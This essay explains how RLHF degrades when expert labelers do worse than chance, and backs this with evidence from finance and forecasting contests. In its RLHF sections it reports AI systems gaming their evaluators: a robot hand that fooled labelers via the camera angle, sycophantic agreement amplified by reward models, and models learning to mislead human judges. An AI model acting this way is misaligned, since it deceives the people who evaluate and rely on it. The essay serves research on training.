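# Training AI on human feedback when typical expert judgment is worse than none

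## What it means for expert judgment to have negative value

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on the judgments that people, called labelers, make about its outputs. Developers use it when people can recognise a good output but nobody can write a formula for one, and it helped turn raw language models into usable assistants. The method rests on the assumption that labelers are right more often than wrong. That assumption is reasonable when they judge which of two summaries reads better, but much less safe when they judge which of two trades will make money. Professional investors' decisions about what to sell, for example, have done worse than selling at random.

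Companies buy this sort of judgment anyway. xAI's *Finance Expert*, a February 2026 job listing, offered quantitative traders $45 to $100 an hour to supply labels, rankings and critiques for training xAI's models. Applicants needed a master's degree or doctorate in a quantitative field, or equivalent professional experience, and publications counted in their favour. xAI did not ask for a record of profitable trades.

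### How opinions become a trained model

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled up the procedure that later systems follow. Their contractors, who were not experts, watched pairs of clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each a second or two long, and picked the better clip. From these choices the researchers fitted a reward model, a second model that gives any output a numerical score. The Bradley-Terry formula links the scores to the choices:

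P(labeler prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two outputs, and only the gap between them matters. Equal scores give each output a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until the formula assigns the highest probability it can to the labelers' actual choices. The main model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

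Developers train language models in the same steps, with two additions described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026). They first train the model to imitate good answers written by people. Then, during the practice stage, they penalise the model for drifting too far from that starting point. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the main model directly from the comparisons, but it is based on the same formula and uses the same labels.

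None of these steps checks a label against the world. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) therefore describes the algorithm's performance as "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition" about what looks correct. In one experiment, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The labelers approved because the camera angle fooled them all in the same way, not because they were careless or dishonest. The researchers had to add thick lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

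### Value against a baseline

The value of a judgment is the average result of acting on it minus the average result of acting on a baseline, which is any simple alternative available, such as a coin toss, a base rate or a market price. A judgment has negative value when people who act on it do worse, on average, than they would have done using the baseline.

Whether expert judgment has negative value depends on the baseline it is compared with. An economist who calls recessions correctly in 80% of years, in a country that has a recession one year in ten, beats a coin toss by 30 percentage points but loses by 10 to someone who predicts "no recession" every year. It also depends on how results are measured. A trader who is right 55% of the time, but makes $1 when right and loses $2 when wrong, loses an average of 35 cents per trade, so a client would do better to stay out of the market. Another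 trader could be wrong most of the time and still make money if the wins are large enough. When experts compare two outputs, the natural baseline is a coin toss, and negative value means picking the better output less than half the time.

Judgment with negative value can still carry information. Someone who is wrong on 60% of yes-or-no questions is a better guide than a coin flip, as long as the person relying on them knows to reverse their answers.

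### Noise, overconfidence and wrong direction

Labelers can do equally badly for quite different reasons. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each give probabilities for a long list of events, half of which happen. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means people expect to do best by reporting what they believe. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Ana, Ben and Carla each average 0.33, so their judgments have negative value against that baseline.

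Ana's forecasts are noisy. For events that happen 60% of the time, she says 30% on some days and 90% on others, for reasons unrelated to the events. Averaging the forecasts of more people like Ana helps because their errors cancel. The average settles near 60% and its Brier score falls towards 0.24, but it takes ten people to get below 0.25, the score for always saying 50%.

Ben is overconfident. He says 90% about events that happen 60% of the time, and 10% about events that happen 40% of the time. A hundred forecasters like Ben would also say 90%, so averaging their forecasts wouldn't help. A developer can correct this by moving Ben's forecasts towards 50%. Reading his 90% as 60% and his 10% as 40% gives a score of 0.24.

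Carla's forecasts lean the wrong way. She says 70% about events that happen 40% of the time, and 30% about events that happen 60% of the time. Shrinking her forecasts toward 50% improves her score, but at best it only matches the baseline of 0.25. To get below 0.25, a developer has to move her forecasts past 50%, reading her 70% as 40%. The developer can therefore either drop her answers or reverse them, and reversing them helps only if she keeps being wrong in the same way.

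Real people mix these faults, but the usual training formulas mainly account for noise. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a labeler answers at random, which still leaves the labeler at least 50% accurate on every pair. Liu and colleagues describe a common refinement that multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a reliability number for each labeler. High reliability means that the labeler's choices follow the scores closely, and zero means that they are random. The formula also allows a negative number, which would describe Carla, but researchers tend not to try one. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) improves on this by letting reliability vary with the question as well as the person, since an expert on one kind of question may know little about another. Even so, the worst of its simulated labelers was no worse than random.

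Negative reliability also means that a developer can't tell a group of good judges from a group of backward ones by their comparisons alone. Reversing the sign of every labeler's reliability and of every score leaves the formula's predictions unchanged, so collecting more comparisons doesn't help. The developer needs information from outside the labels to distinguish the two cases.

### Why more labelers can make things worse

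The standard response to unreliable labels is to collect several per question and take the majority answer. The justification goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that if voters judge a yes-or-no question independently, each with the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100% as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the voters to repeated tosses of one coin biased towards the truth.

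When independent labelers choose between two options and each is right less than half the time, adding more labelers makes the majority less accurate. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority of 5 labelers is right about 32% of the time, and the majority of 25 is right about 15% of the time. *Examining Independence in Ensemble Sentiment Analysis* (2024) gives the corresponding result for machine classifiers that choose among several categories. If each does worse than random guessing, the majority moves away from the true label as the number of classifiers grows.

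| Number of labelers | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time | Right 90% on half the questions, 40% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 65% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 65% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 58% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 51% |

The last column is probably the more realistic worry. Few labelers are wrong about everything, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people who are right on most questions can be wrong on most questions of a particular kind, such as trials in which a witness seems honest but is lying. In the table's example, the average labeler is right 65% of the time, but the majority vote of a large group is barely more accurate than a coin flip, because it gets nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong. A developer who checked only the labelers' average accuracy would miss this problem.

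These figures assume independent errors. Labelers who read the same news and went to the same schools will often make the same mistakes, and in the extreme case, where they always agree, 25 labelers are exactly as accurate as one. Shared errors slow the decline in the 40% column, but they also remove most of the benefit of using a group of decent judges. AI judges have the same limitation. In tests reported in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), polling one AI judge repeatedly improved its verdicts for the first three to five votes but did little after that, because more votes can't correct an error the judge makes every time.

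### What optimisation does to a shared error

A reward model does something like majority voting over thousands of labels, so random mistakes mostly cancel out but mistakes that many labelers share remain. Suppose that on some kind of question labelers prefer the good answer to the bad one 40% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a score gap of ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41, so the reward model scores the bad answer higher. More labels from the same people only make that estimate more precise.

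For the practice stage that follows, Liu and colleagues give the ideal solution under the drift penalty. It multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/τ), where r is the answer's score and τ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the starting model gives the good and the bad answer equally often and τ is 1, the trained model gives the good answer 40% of the time, as often as the labelers chose it. If τ is 0.1, which means the developer is optimising harder, the model gives the good answer less than 2% of the time, so it is wrong far more often than the labelers were.

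Expert judgment with negative value is a worse problem than the familiar one with reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, whose experiments *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises, found that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower performance as measured by a better one. A developer can hope to stop training before that happens, but when labels tend to favour worse outputs, performance declines from the first step. Most cases will fall between these two. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into a part that tracks real acceptability and a spurious part that labellers happened to reward, and gives an example in which training lowers true acceptance even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

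The best evidence from actual reward models concerns flattery. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took factual questions and had the user suggest a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. Agreeing scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then increased the optimisation pressure by sampling more replies and keeping the one with the top score. As the pressure rose, the model endorsed the user's error more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less often where it favoured correction. The questions were designed to elicit sycophancy, so the 30–40% figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. The mechanism does carry over, because the sign of the reward's error determines whether optimisation makes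 the model more or less sycophantic, and the amount of optimisation determines how large the change is.

Training might also turn decent judges into bad ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long story was correct, with a model arguing for one of them. The judges erred 42.9% of the time before RLHF and 58.5% of the time after it, which is worse than chance. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a critique, traced much of this to bugs. The reward model never saw the story, and the main model usually saw too little of it to answer, so it could learn to sound right but had little way to learn to answer correctly. When the critics fixed a related version of the experiment, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They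 did not rerun the version behind the 58.5% figure or repeat the tests on people. That figure is therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, but better evidence that competent readers can fall below chance when judging arguments from a system rewarded only for persuasion.

### Questions with no fact to be wrong about

These calculations assume that each question has a right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the controversial premise of jury theorems, and notes that judgments of taste may express desires rather than beliefs that can be true or false. If a labeler prefers the shorter of two poems, no later result will prove her wrong, so her accuracy can't be compared with a baseline and it makes little sense to call her taste worse than useless. Liu and colleagues list several candidates for whose taste the model ought to follow, including the average person's,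 a subgroup's and each user's own, but choosing among them sets a target for the model and doesn't measure error.

Judgments about values can still be noisy, because people can give inconsistent answers to the same question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many answers to questions about values are not preferences, because people answer without holding an opinion or make one up from cues in the wording. When they removed the most inconsistent labelers, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the choice of labelers matters a great deal. It doesn't show that the removed labelers tended to choose the wrong answer, since there is no outcome to check either group's answers against.

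Many questions put to experts are partly about facts and partly about preferences. Whether a bond fund will beat cash next year is a matter of fact, but how much of a pension its owner should risk on the answer is mostly a matter of preference. A labeler who only says which of two pieces of financial advice is "better" answers both questions at once. Only the forecast could have been checked against what happened, and nobody can later separate it from the labeler's appetite for risk.

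## Why competition can make expert judgment worse than chance

A labeler can give a purely factual forecast, unaffected by any taste for risk, and still do worse than a coin toss. This happens most easily where people compete. A geologist gets better at judging rocks by studying them, but a trader who studies a stock faces others who have studied it too, profit from her mistakes and adapt when she improves. Trading, betting and poker are all adversarial competitive domains in this sense.

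Good competitors alone, though, should only reduce an expert to the level of a coin toss. Doing worse than that requires another cause, such as trading costs, opponents who choose which of her bets to take, or a mistake she shares with everyone else.

### What prices leave for an expert to add

A good company is a good investment only if it is better than its price implies. Other experts also know most of what an expert knows about a company, and their trading has already moved the price.

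Suppose 100 analysts each estimate what a share is worth. Their errors are independent and equally large on average, and the price settles at the average of their estimates. One analyst thinks the share is worth $110 when it trades at $100. Her estimate contains information about the company, but the $10 gap contains none about whether the share is cheap. If her error is e and the average error of all 100 analysts is m, the share is overpriced by m, and she disagrees with the price by e − m. If each analyst's error has variance σ², the covariance of m with e is σ²/100, because her estimate makes up a hundredth of the average. The variance of m is also σ²/100, so the covariance of m with e − m is zero. If the errors follow a bell curve, her "buy" and "sell" calls will be right half the time, even though her estimates are as accurate on average as the other analysts'.

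Real prices can't be quite this good, because nobody would pay for research that never earned anything back. Alpha Architect's *Is Active Investing Doomed as a Negative Sum Game* (2021) describes a compromise proposed by the economists Grossman and Stiglitz, in which investors who pay for information earn just enough extra to cover its cost. In such a market, an expert's calls would be slightly better than chance, but whoever paid for the research would gain about nothing after that expense.

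### Costs and the average player

Costs push the average active investor below the baseline, and showing this requires no theory of prices. Sharpe (1991), in *The Arithmetic of Active Management*, defined a passive investor as someone who holds every security in a market in proportion to its value, and an active investor as anyone else. The market's return is the weighted average of the two groups' returns. Before costs, passive investors earn the market's return, so active investors as a group must earn it too, and any active investor who beats the market does so at the expense of other active investors. But active investors pay more for research and trading. If the market returns 8%, and costs are 1% for active investors and 0.1% for passive ones, the average active dollar earns 7% and the average passive dollar earns 7.9%.

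Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, objected that Sharpe's equality holds only if the market portfolio never changes. Companies issue and buy back shares, and indexes change their members, so even passive investors have to trade, and active managers as a group can outperform them. The equality is therefore approximate for stock markets, though it is exact for a poker table where the house takes a cut of each pot.

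The arithmetic is about dollars, not people. As Sharpe pointed out, professionals could beat the market as a group if amateurs lost enough, and a minority can keep winning, as a small group of traders seems to do on the prediction market Polymarket. Before costs, the average actively invested dollar only ties with the market, so the arithmetic doesn't show that anyone's judgment is worse than chance.

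But the typical player can do worse than the average dollar. In *Why Indexing Works* (2015), Heaton, Polson and Witte imagine an index of five stocks, of which four return 10% and one returns 50%, so the index returns 18%. A manager who holds one or two stocks in equal amounts has 15 possible portfolios. These also average 18%, but ten miss the winner and return only 10%. If managers picked at random, two-thirds would trail the index even before costs. Real markets are lopsided in the same way. Heaton and colleagues cite Bessembinder's finding that 4% of US stocks account for the market's entire gain since 1926.

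This affects how much anyone can conclude from the best-known figures on fund managers. *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard* (Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty) found that 72% of institutional equity accounts trailed their benchmarks before fees over the ten years to 2025, and 80% trailed after fees. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) found that 67% of active large-cap US funds trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, down from 79% in 2025. Both scorecards come from S&P, which sells indexes, but Morningstar (2026) compared active funds with passive funds that people can buy and also found that most active funds trailed. InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026* (2026) puts Morningstar's ten-year figure at 75%.

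An index is the right baseline for a client who could buy it instead. But a manager who picked stocks at random would usually trail the index too, so these figures are poor evidence that managers choose worse than chance. To test whether a manager's labels are worse than chance, a developer should compare them with random choices from the same stocks.

### When opponents choose which bets to accept

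Suppose a trader is right about 55% of the trades she proposes. She can't trade alone, and the people on the other side have some information of their own. They accept 40% of her offers when she is right and 80% when she is wrong. Out of 100 offers:

| | Offers she makes | Offers that counterparties accept |
|---|---|---|
| She is right | 55 | 22 |
| She is wrong | 45 | 36 |
| Total | 100 | 58 |

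She is right in 22 of her 58 completed trades, or about 38%. If each trade wins or loses $1, she loses $14, whereas she would have made $10 if all 100 of her offers had been accepted. In general, if someone is right with probability p, and counterparties accept a fraction a of her good offers and b of her bad ones, she is right in pa / (pa + (1 − p)b) of completed trades. Counterparties could be much less discerning than in this example and still erase her edge. With p at 55%, they only need to be 22% more likely to accept a bad offer than a good one.

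Economists call this adverse selection, and professional dealers set their prices to allow for it. A market maker posts one price at which he will buy and a higher one at which he will sell, and anyone can trade with him. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes a 1971 essay, published under the name Bagehot, on how such a dealer survives. He loses to people who trade because they know something, and has to make up the loss from people who trade for other reasons, such as needing cash. A wider gap between his two prices reduces his losses to the first group and increases his gains from the second. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, showed that when some traders are better informed, even a dealer who doesn't mind risk and expects no profit has to set a gap. A trader who makes offers without charging for this risk loses money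 on average.

Amateur investors often do this when they place limit orders, standing offers to buy or sell at a stated price. Suppose an investor offers to buy a share at $98 when it trades at $100. If good news arrives, the price rises and his order goes unfilled. If bad news arrives, other traders sell to him at $98 and the price falls to $90. Linnainmaa (2010), in *Do Limit Orders Alter Inferences about Investor Performance and Behavior?*, combined simulations with the trading records of all individual investors in Finland. He found that limit orders explain a large part of these investors' poor returns after trading, including their losses around earnings announcements. Much of what looked like bad judgment about companies came from which of their orders were filled.

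So the same person's judgment can have positive value on a questionnaire and negative value in a market. If a developer asks the trader about a fixed list of stocks, her answers are right 55% of the time. If the developer uses the model's copy of her judgment to make offers, those offers face the same selective counterparties she does, and the model is right in 38% of completed trades. Reversing her calls would make the results worse, because the reversed offers would be right only 45% of the time, and equally selective counterparties would lower that to 29% of completed trades.

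### Mistaking recent trends for the future

Independent mistakes tend to cancel out in a price, but a mistake that most people make at once can move the price. The best-documented candidate for such a shared mistake is the habit of expecting whatever happened recently to continue.

Greenwood and Shleifer (2014), in *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*, compared six measures of investors' expectations for the stock market from 1963 to 2011. Those surveyed or tracked included individual investors, market newsletter writers and finance chiefs of large US companies. The measures moved closely together, and all tended to be high after the market had risen. Shleifer (2019), in *The Return of Survey Expectations*, plotted the returns that individual investors in a Gallup survey expected over the next 12 months against the market's returns over the previous 12, and the two lines nearly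 coincided. Investors also acted on these beliefs, moving money into stock funds when they were optimistic.

The correlation between the Gallup forecasts and the market's return over the following year was negative but not statistically significant, so we can't tell from the data whether the investors tended to predict the wrong direction or were just uninformed. Even if they were just uninformed, their forecasts had negative value relative to a simple baseline, because a forecast that varies without tracking the outcome has a larger squared error than the long-run average repeated every year.

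Greenwood and Shleifer also found a strong negative correlation between the returns investors expected in surveys and the returns that standard economic models predicted. In those models, prices are high when investors accept low future returns, but real investors expected high returns when prices were high. This is weaker evidence that investors were wrong, because it compares their expectations with a model's predictions rather than with actual returns. Shleifer uses it mainly to argue against the models.

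Stock analysts, whose job is to forecast companies' profits, seem to make a similar mistake. Shleifer and his co-authors sorted US stocks in each year from 1981 to 2015 by analysts' forecasts of long-term earnings growth. Over the next year, the tenth of stocks with the most optimistic forecasts returned 3% on average, while the tenth with the most pessimistic forecasts returned 15%.

Companies that went on to grow spectacularly were much more common among the analysts' favourites than among the stocks they disliked. But the analysts overestimated how many such companies there would be, and stock prices reflected the same over-optimism. Their forecasts therefore helped identify companies that might become giants but were misleading about which stocks to buy. A developer who used these forecasts as labels would need to know whether the model was going to identify potential giants or pick stocks.

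*Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern for the market as a whole. It combined analysts' long-term forecasts for companies in the S&P 500 into one index. When the index was high, the market tended to do badly afterward, and the index alone accounted for 25% of the variation in returns over the next five years. Forecasts of earnings one year ahead had almost no power to predict returns, which suggests that the problem is long-range optimism rather than analysts' forecasts in general.

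Economists who doubt that this is plain error have three main objections, and Bordalo and colleagues reply to each:

- **Appetite for risk may change.** When people feel safe, they may knowingly pay high prices and accept low returns, and analysts may just happen to be cheerful at the same time. But after analysts raised their forecasts, earnings growth itself tended to fall short of them. A change in investors' appetite for risk doesn't explain why analysts were wrong about earnings.
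- **Analysts may work backwards from prices.** They could be reporting whatever growth rate would justify the current share price. In that case the forecasts should stop predicting returns once price ratios enter the calculation, and they didn't.
- **Analysts have conflicts of interest.** They may flatter companies that their employers want as clients. The researchers answer that flattery is unlikely to explain why forecasts rise and fall over time, and that they used median forecasts for large companies that brokerages cover anyway.

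Even if the last objection is right, the forecasts would still be bad training data, because a flattering label misleads a model as much as an honest mistake does. The small amount of data is a more serious worry, since there are only seven non-overlapping five-year periods between 1981 and 2015. Using simulations that allowed for statistical bias, Bordalo and colleagues found that a relationship this strong would still arise by chance about 3.5% of the time. That is decent evidence for the direction of the effect, but not for its exact size.

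### Skilled buyers who sell badly

People can unlearn a bad habit if they can see its effect in their results, but investment results are extremely noisy. Heaton and colleagues cite a calculation for a stock whose annual return and volatility are both 20%. Estimating its average return to within one percentage point takes about 1,550 years of prices, because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of years (1.96 × 20% / √1,550 ≈ 1%).

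The clearest evidence of experts doing worse than random choice concerns a decision on which they get particularly little feedback. *Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2021) studied 783 institutional portfolios, worth $573 million on average, between 2000 and 2016. Most belonged to clients such as pension funds that had hired a manager to pick a limited number of stocks. The data included daily records of every holding, 2.4 million purchases and 2 million sales. These managers were good at their jobs, and the average portfolio beat its benchmark by about 2.6% a year.

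The daily records made it possible to compare each decision with a random one the manager could have made instead. For a purchase, the alternative was to put the same money into a random stock already in the portfolio. For a sale, it was to sell some other holding at random. A sale therefore has positive value if the stock sold later does worse than the average stock the manager could have sold. The results below are in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) and are adjusted for common risk factors.

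| Days after the trade | Purchases against random purchases | Sales against random sales |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | +34 | +3 |
| 90 | +58 | −21 |
| 180 | +83 | −50 |
| 270 | +98 | −69 |
| 365 | +116 | −80 |

After a year, the managers' purchases had beaten random purchases by more than one percentage point, but their sales had trailed random sales by 0.8 points. The standard error was 0.2 points, so the selling loss is very unlikely to be due to chance. A large sale can push a stock's price down for a few days, and the recovery can then make the sale look worse than it was, but leaving out the first week after each trade made the loss slightly larger. The one-year loss stayed between 0.49 and 1.04 points in other versions of the test, which matched stocks on size and past returns or dropped stocks that were small or hard to trade.

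Akepanidtaworn and colleagues think the managers paid less attention to selling. In interviews, managers described selling as a way to raise money for the next purchase. Stocks with the most extreme recent returns, good or bad, were over 50% more likely to leave the portfolio than stocks with middling returns, although recent returns had almost no bearing on purchases. Among the extreme performers, managers tended to drop small positions that they had never built up, and these sales accounted for much of the loss. A given manager's sales lost almost 180 basis points a year relative to random sales in the periods when that manager relied most on extreme returns, but lost nothing in the periods when the manager relied on them least.

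Earnings announcements offer another test because they force managers to look at stocks they already own. Over the following year, sales made on announcement days did 154 basis points better than sales on other days. That put them about 79 basis points ahead of random selling, whereas the managers' sales usually do worse than random. Purchases did not improve, which fits the attention explanation because managers were already paying attention to what they bought. But announcements also bring new information, and the standard error on the 154-point difference is 80 points. The evidence that these managers can sell well is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they usually don't.

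No opponent forces portfolio managers into this mistake. They probably keep making it because nobody shows it to them. Standard performance reports expose bad purchases better than bad sales, because a bad purchase stays in the portfolio and loses money, while a stock they sold is no longer there. One manager told the researchers that after selling a stock he deleted its name from his list of companies to research.

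The value of a judgment therefore depends on the task and the circumstances as well as the person. A client who checked only the 2.6% would have good reason to trust the manager's opinion on what to sell.

### The M6 forecasting competition

Fund managers' trades reveal their opinions only indirectly, but teams in the M6 competition had to state probabilities. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues organised the competition and analysed it in *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023). From March 2022, teams competed for $300,000 in prizes over 12 four-week rounds. The assets were 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like stocks). Before each round, teams had to submit a portfolio and, for each asset, the probability that its return would land in the top fifth of the 100, the second fifth, and so on down.

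The organisers scored forecasts with a measure related to the Brier score. It penalises probability more heavily the further it lies from the fifth where the asset finished, and a perfect score is zero. A team that knows nothing scores 0.160 if it gives each fifth a 20% chance, but averages 0.320 if it picks a fifth at random and claims to be certain.

Of the 163 teams that entered at the start, only 38, or 23.3%, beat the know-nothing forecast, and none improved on it by more than 2.2%. The median score was 0.162, slightly worse than the know-nothing forecast, and some teams did far worse, which raised the mean to 0.179. About 25 teams had submitted equal probabilities and so could only tie, but even among the other 138, fewer than three in ten did better. In the investment contest, 47 teams beat a portfolio that held all 100 assets equally, and only 11 teams beat both baselines.

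Overconfidence explains at least part of this. Even among the 38 successful teams, outcomes that forecasters gave a probability above 30% happened less often than they predicted, and the gap grew as their confidence rose.

The result is weaker evidence about human experts than it might seem. Around two-thirds of entries relied on statistical or machine-learning methods, and only 14 relied on judgment alone. Those 14 had a slightly better average forecasting score than the data-driven entries, 0.175 against 0.182, but a slightly worse average rank and much worse investment results. They are too few to support firm conclusions from these comparisons. Many teams also lost interest, and 39 of the 163 submitted only once, at the start. When a team sent nothing new, the organisers reused its last submission, so some of the poor scores came from forecasts that were months old. However, Makridakis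 and colleagues found little correlation overall between how often a team updated and how well it did.

The organisers got a more encouraging result when they averaged the 138 sets of forecasts that differed from the know-nothing one. The average beat the know-nothing forecast, although most of the individual sets had not. Averaging only the best 5% to 15% of teams did better than the best single team, though nobody could have known in advance which teams those would be.

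Much of the error was noise and overconfidence that differed from team to team, so averaging the forecasts removed a good deal of it and left what the teams knew in common. Some of that shared knowledge may have been little use for making money. For example, a volatile stock is more likely than a bond fund to finish in the top or bottom fifth, and a team that knows this can improve its score without knowing which of the two it will be. That would help explain why forecasting accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with investment results. Averaging was also less reliable for portfolios, where the combined choice beat the baseline only after the organisers dropped roughly the worst fifth of teams.

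M6 also gave its teams better feedback than most investors get, with a public leaderboard that updated every day for a year, but they still couldn't learn much from it about their skill as investors. The best teams made returns of around 30% while others lost up to 46%, yet Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, found that the risk-adjusted results were compatible with every team being equally skilled (p = 0.926). When he simulated teams that chose their portfolios at random, the top 1% did about as well as the real top 1%. Longer records don't necessarily help. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2024*, US stock funds in the top half of the rankings stayed there for five years less often than they would have by chance. A developer who recruited the winners of a contest like M6 as labelers might be selecting people who were only lucky.

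## Testing labelers before training on their answers

A degree, a job title or one good year in a contest is weak evidence that someone's labels will improve a model. A developer can get better evidence by testing candidates before buying any training data from them:

1. Collect past questions with known outcomes, of the same kind that the labelers will answer in training. Analysts who can spot future giants may still pick bad stocks, so a test of one skill doesn't cover the other. It's best to use every question from some period, or a random sample, because the cases people remember are mostly the surprising ones.
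2. Choose the baseline, the scoring method and the number of questions before looking at any answers. A developer who tries several baselines afterwards can often find one that makes a labeler look good and another that makes the same labeler look bad.
3. Have the labelers answer without hindsight, using only what people knew on a stated date. Traders remember which stocks soared, so it helps to remove names and dates. Questions that will resolve in the next few weeks are safer, since nobody knows the answers yet.
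4. Score every answer and judge the labeler on the average. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that a good decision can turn out badly through luck alone. A trader who loses a bet that had a 60% chance of winning hasn't made a mistake, but over hundreds of bets the luck mostly averages out.
5. If the labelers do worse than the baseline, find out whether they are noisy, overconfident or wrong in direction, because each fault needs a different remedy.

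### How the baseline can decide the verdict

*Financial Prediction Markets* (Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares Wall Street analysts with bettors on Polymarket. In September 2025 Polymarket introduced contracts that pay $1 if a company's quarterly earnings per share exceed the analysts' average forecast, and nothing otherwise. That forecast is fixed when the contract opens, typically 6 to 10 days before the company reports. A price of 70 cents implies roughly a 70% chance that the company will beat the forecast, and the researchers counted any price above 50 cents as a prediction that it would.

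| Forecast | Companies | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Market, 7 days before | 139 | 68% |
| Market, 5 days before | 258 | 74% |
| Market, 3 days before | 290 | 76% |
| Market, 1 day before | 294 | 77% |
| Analysts | 171 | 62% |
| Saying "beat" every time | 299 | 74% |

Gomez-Cram's article for general readers, *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, reports that one day ahead, the markets were right 78% of the time and the analysts 62%. Both did better than a coin toss. But 74% of the companies beat the forecast, so someone who always predicted "beat" would have been right 12 percentage points more often than the analysts.

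The market's advantage over the one-word rule is much less certain. A day before the announcements, the two disagreed only on the 53 or so companies that the market expected to miss. The market was right on roughly 32 and wrong on 21, and 53 flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about one time in six.

A base rate is a fair baseline only if the developer could have known it beforehand, and this one was public. FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2025), published the month before the contracts began, put the share of S&P 500 companies beating forecasts at 78% over five years and 75% over ten. The rate does vary by year and by group of companies. Gómez-Cram and colleagues found that only about 45% of companies beat forecasts in 1983, when always predicting a beat would have been less accurate than a coin toss. *S&P 500 Earnings Season Update* (Butters, 2025) reported that 82% of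 the S&P 500 companies that had announced results in the same season as the contracts beat their forecasts, compared with 74% of Polymarket's companies, which included smaller ones.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the analysts. The researchers inferred analysts' predictions from whether they raised or lowered their published forecasts after the contract opened, without asking them whether companies would beat the forecast. A common explanation for the high rate of beats is that analysts deliberately forecast low to please company managers, so an analyst could publish a lower number while privately expecting a beat. This matters mainly to a developer who plans to hire analysts and ask them directly, rather than train on their published forecasts.

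When the baseline is a market price, the developer should use the price at the moment the labeler answered, because news can move it within an hour. On 2 October 2025, Tesla announced strong deliveries, and the price of its contract rose from 44 cents at 9:02 a.m. to 80 cents by 9:53. A labeler who answered at ten had more information than one who answered at nine, although the extra information would have misled them, because Tesla missed its forecast.

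Counting right answers can also hide useful information, which a test can credit only if it asks for probabilities. JBizNews' *Anonymous Polymarket Bettors Predict Earnings Better Than Wall Street* reports a finding by the brokerage Wolfe Research that when Polymarket users bet on a miss, the company missed 44% of the time, against a historical rate of 18%. A labeler who copied those "miss" calls would be wrong more often than right, but a shareholder would want to know that the risk had more than doubled. The analysts' revisions were informative too, since companies beat the forecast about 82% of the time after an upward revision and about 64% of the time after a downward one.

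### Separating calibration from discrimination

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into parts. The developer groups together all the events to which a labeler gave the same probability, and works out how often the events in each group happened. Then:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

If b is the share of all events that happened, uncertainty is b(1 − b), which is also the score a labeler would get by stating b every time. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and b. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its frequency.

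Prati and Johari (2026) derive the formula in full in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*. In a group where the labeler gives a probability of p and a share f of the events happen, the average squared error is f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p², which equals f(1 − f) + (p − f)². The term (p − f)² is the group's miscalibration. Averaged over all the groups, f(1 − f) equals uncertainty minus discrimination.

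Ben, the overconfident forecaster from earlier, says 90% for events that happen 60% of the time and 10% for events that happen 40% of the time. Half of the events happen, so uncertainty is 0.25. His discrimination is (0.6 − 0.5)² = 0.01 and his miscalibration is (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09, so his score is 0.25 − 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.33. Restating his forecasts as 60% and 40% removes the miscalibration and lowers his score to 0.24, just below the 0.25 he would get by always forecasting 50%.

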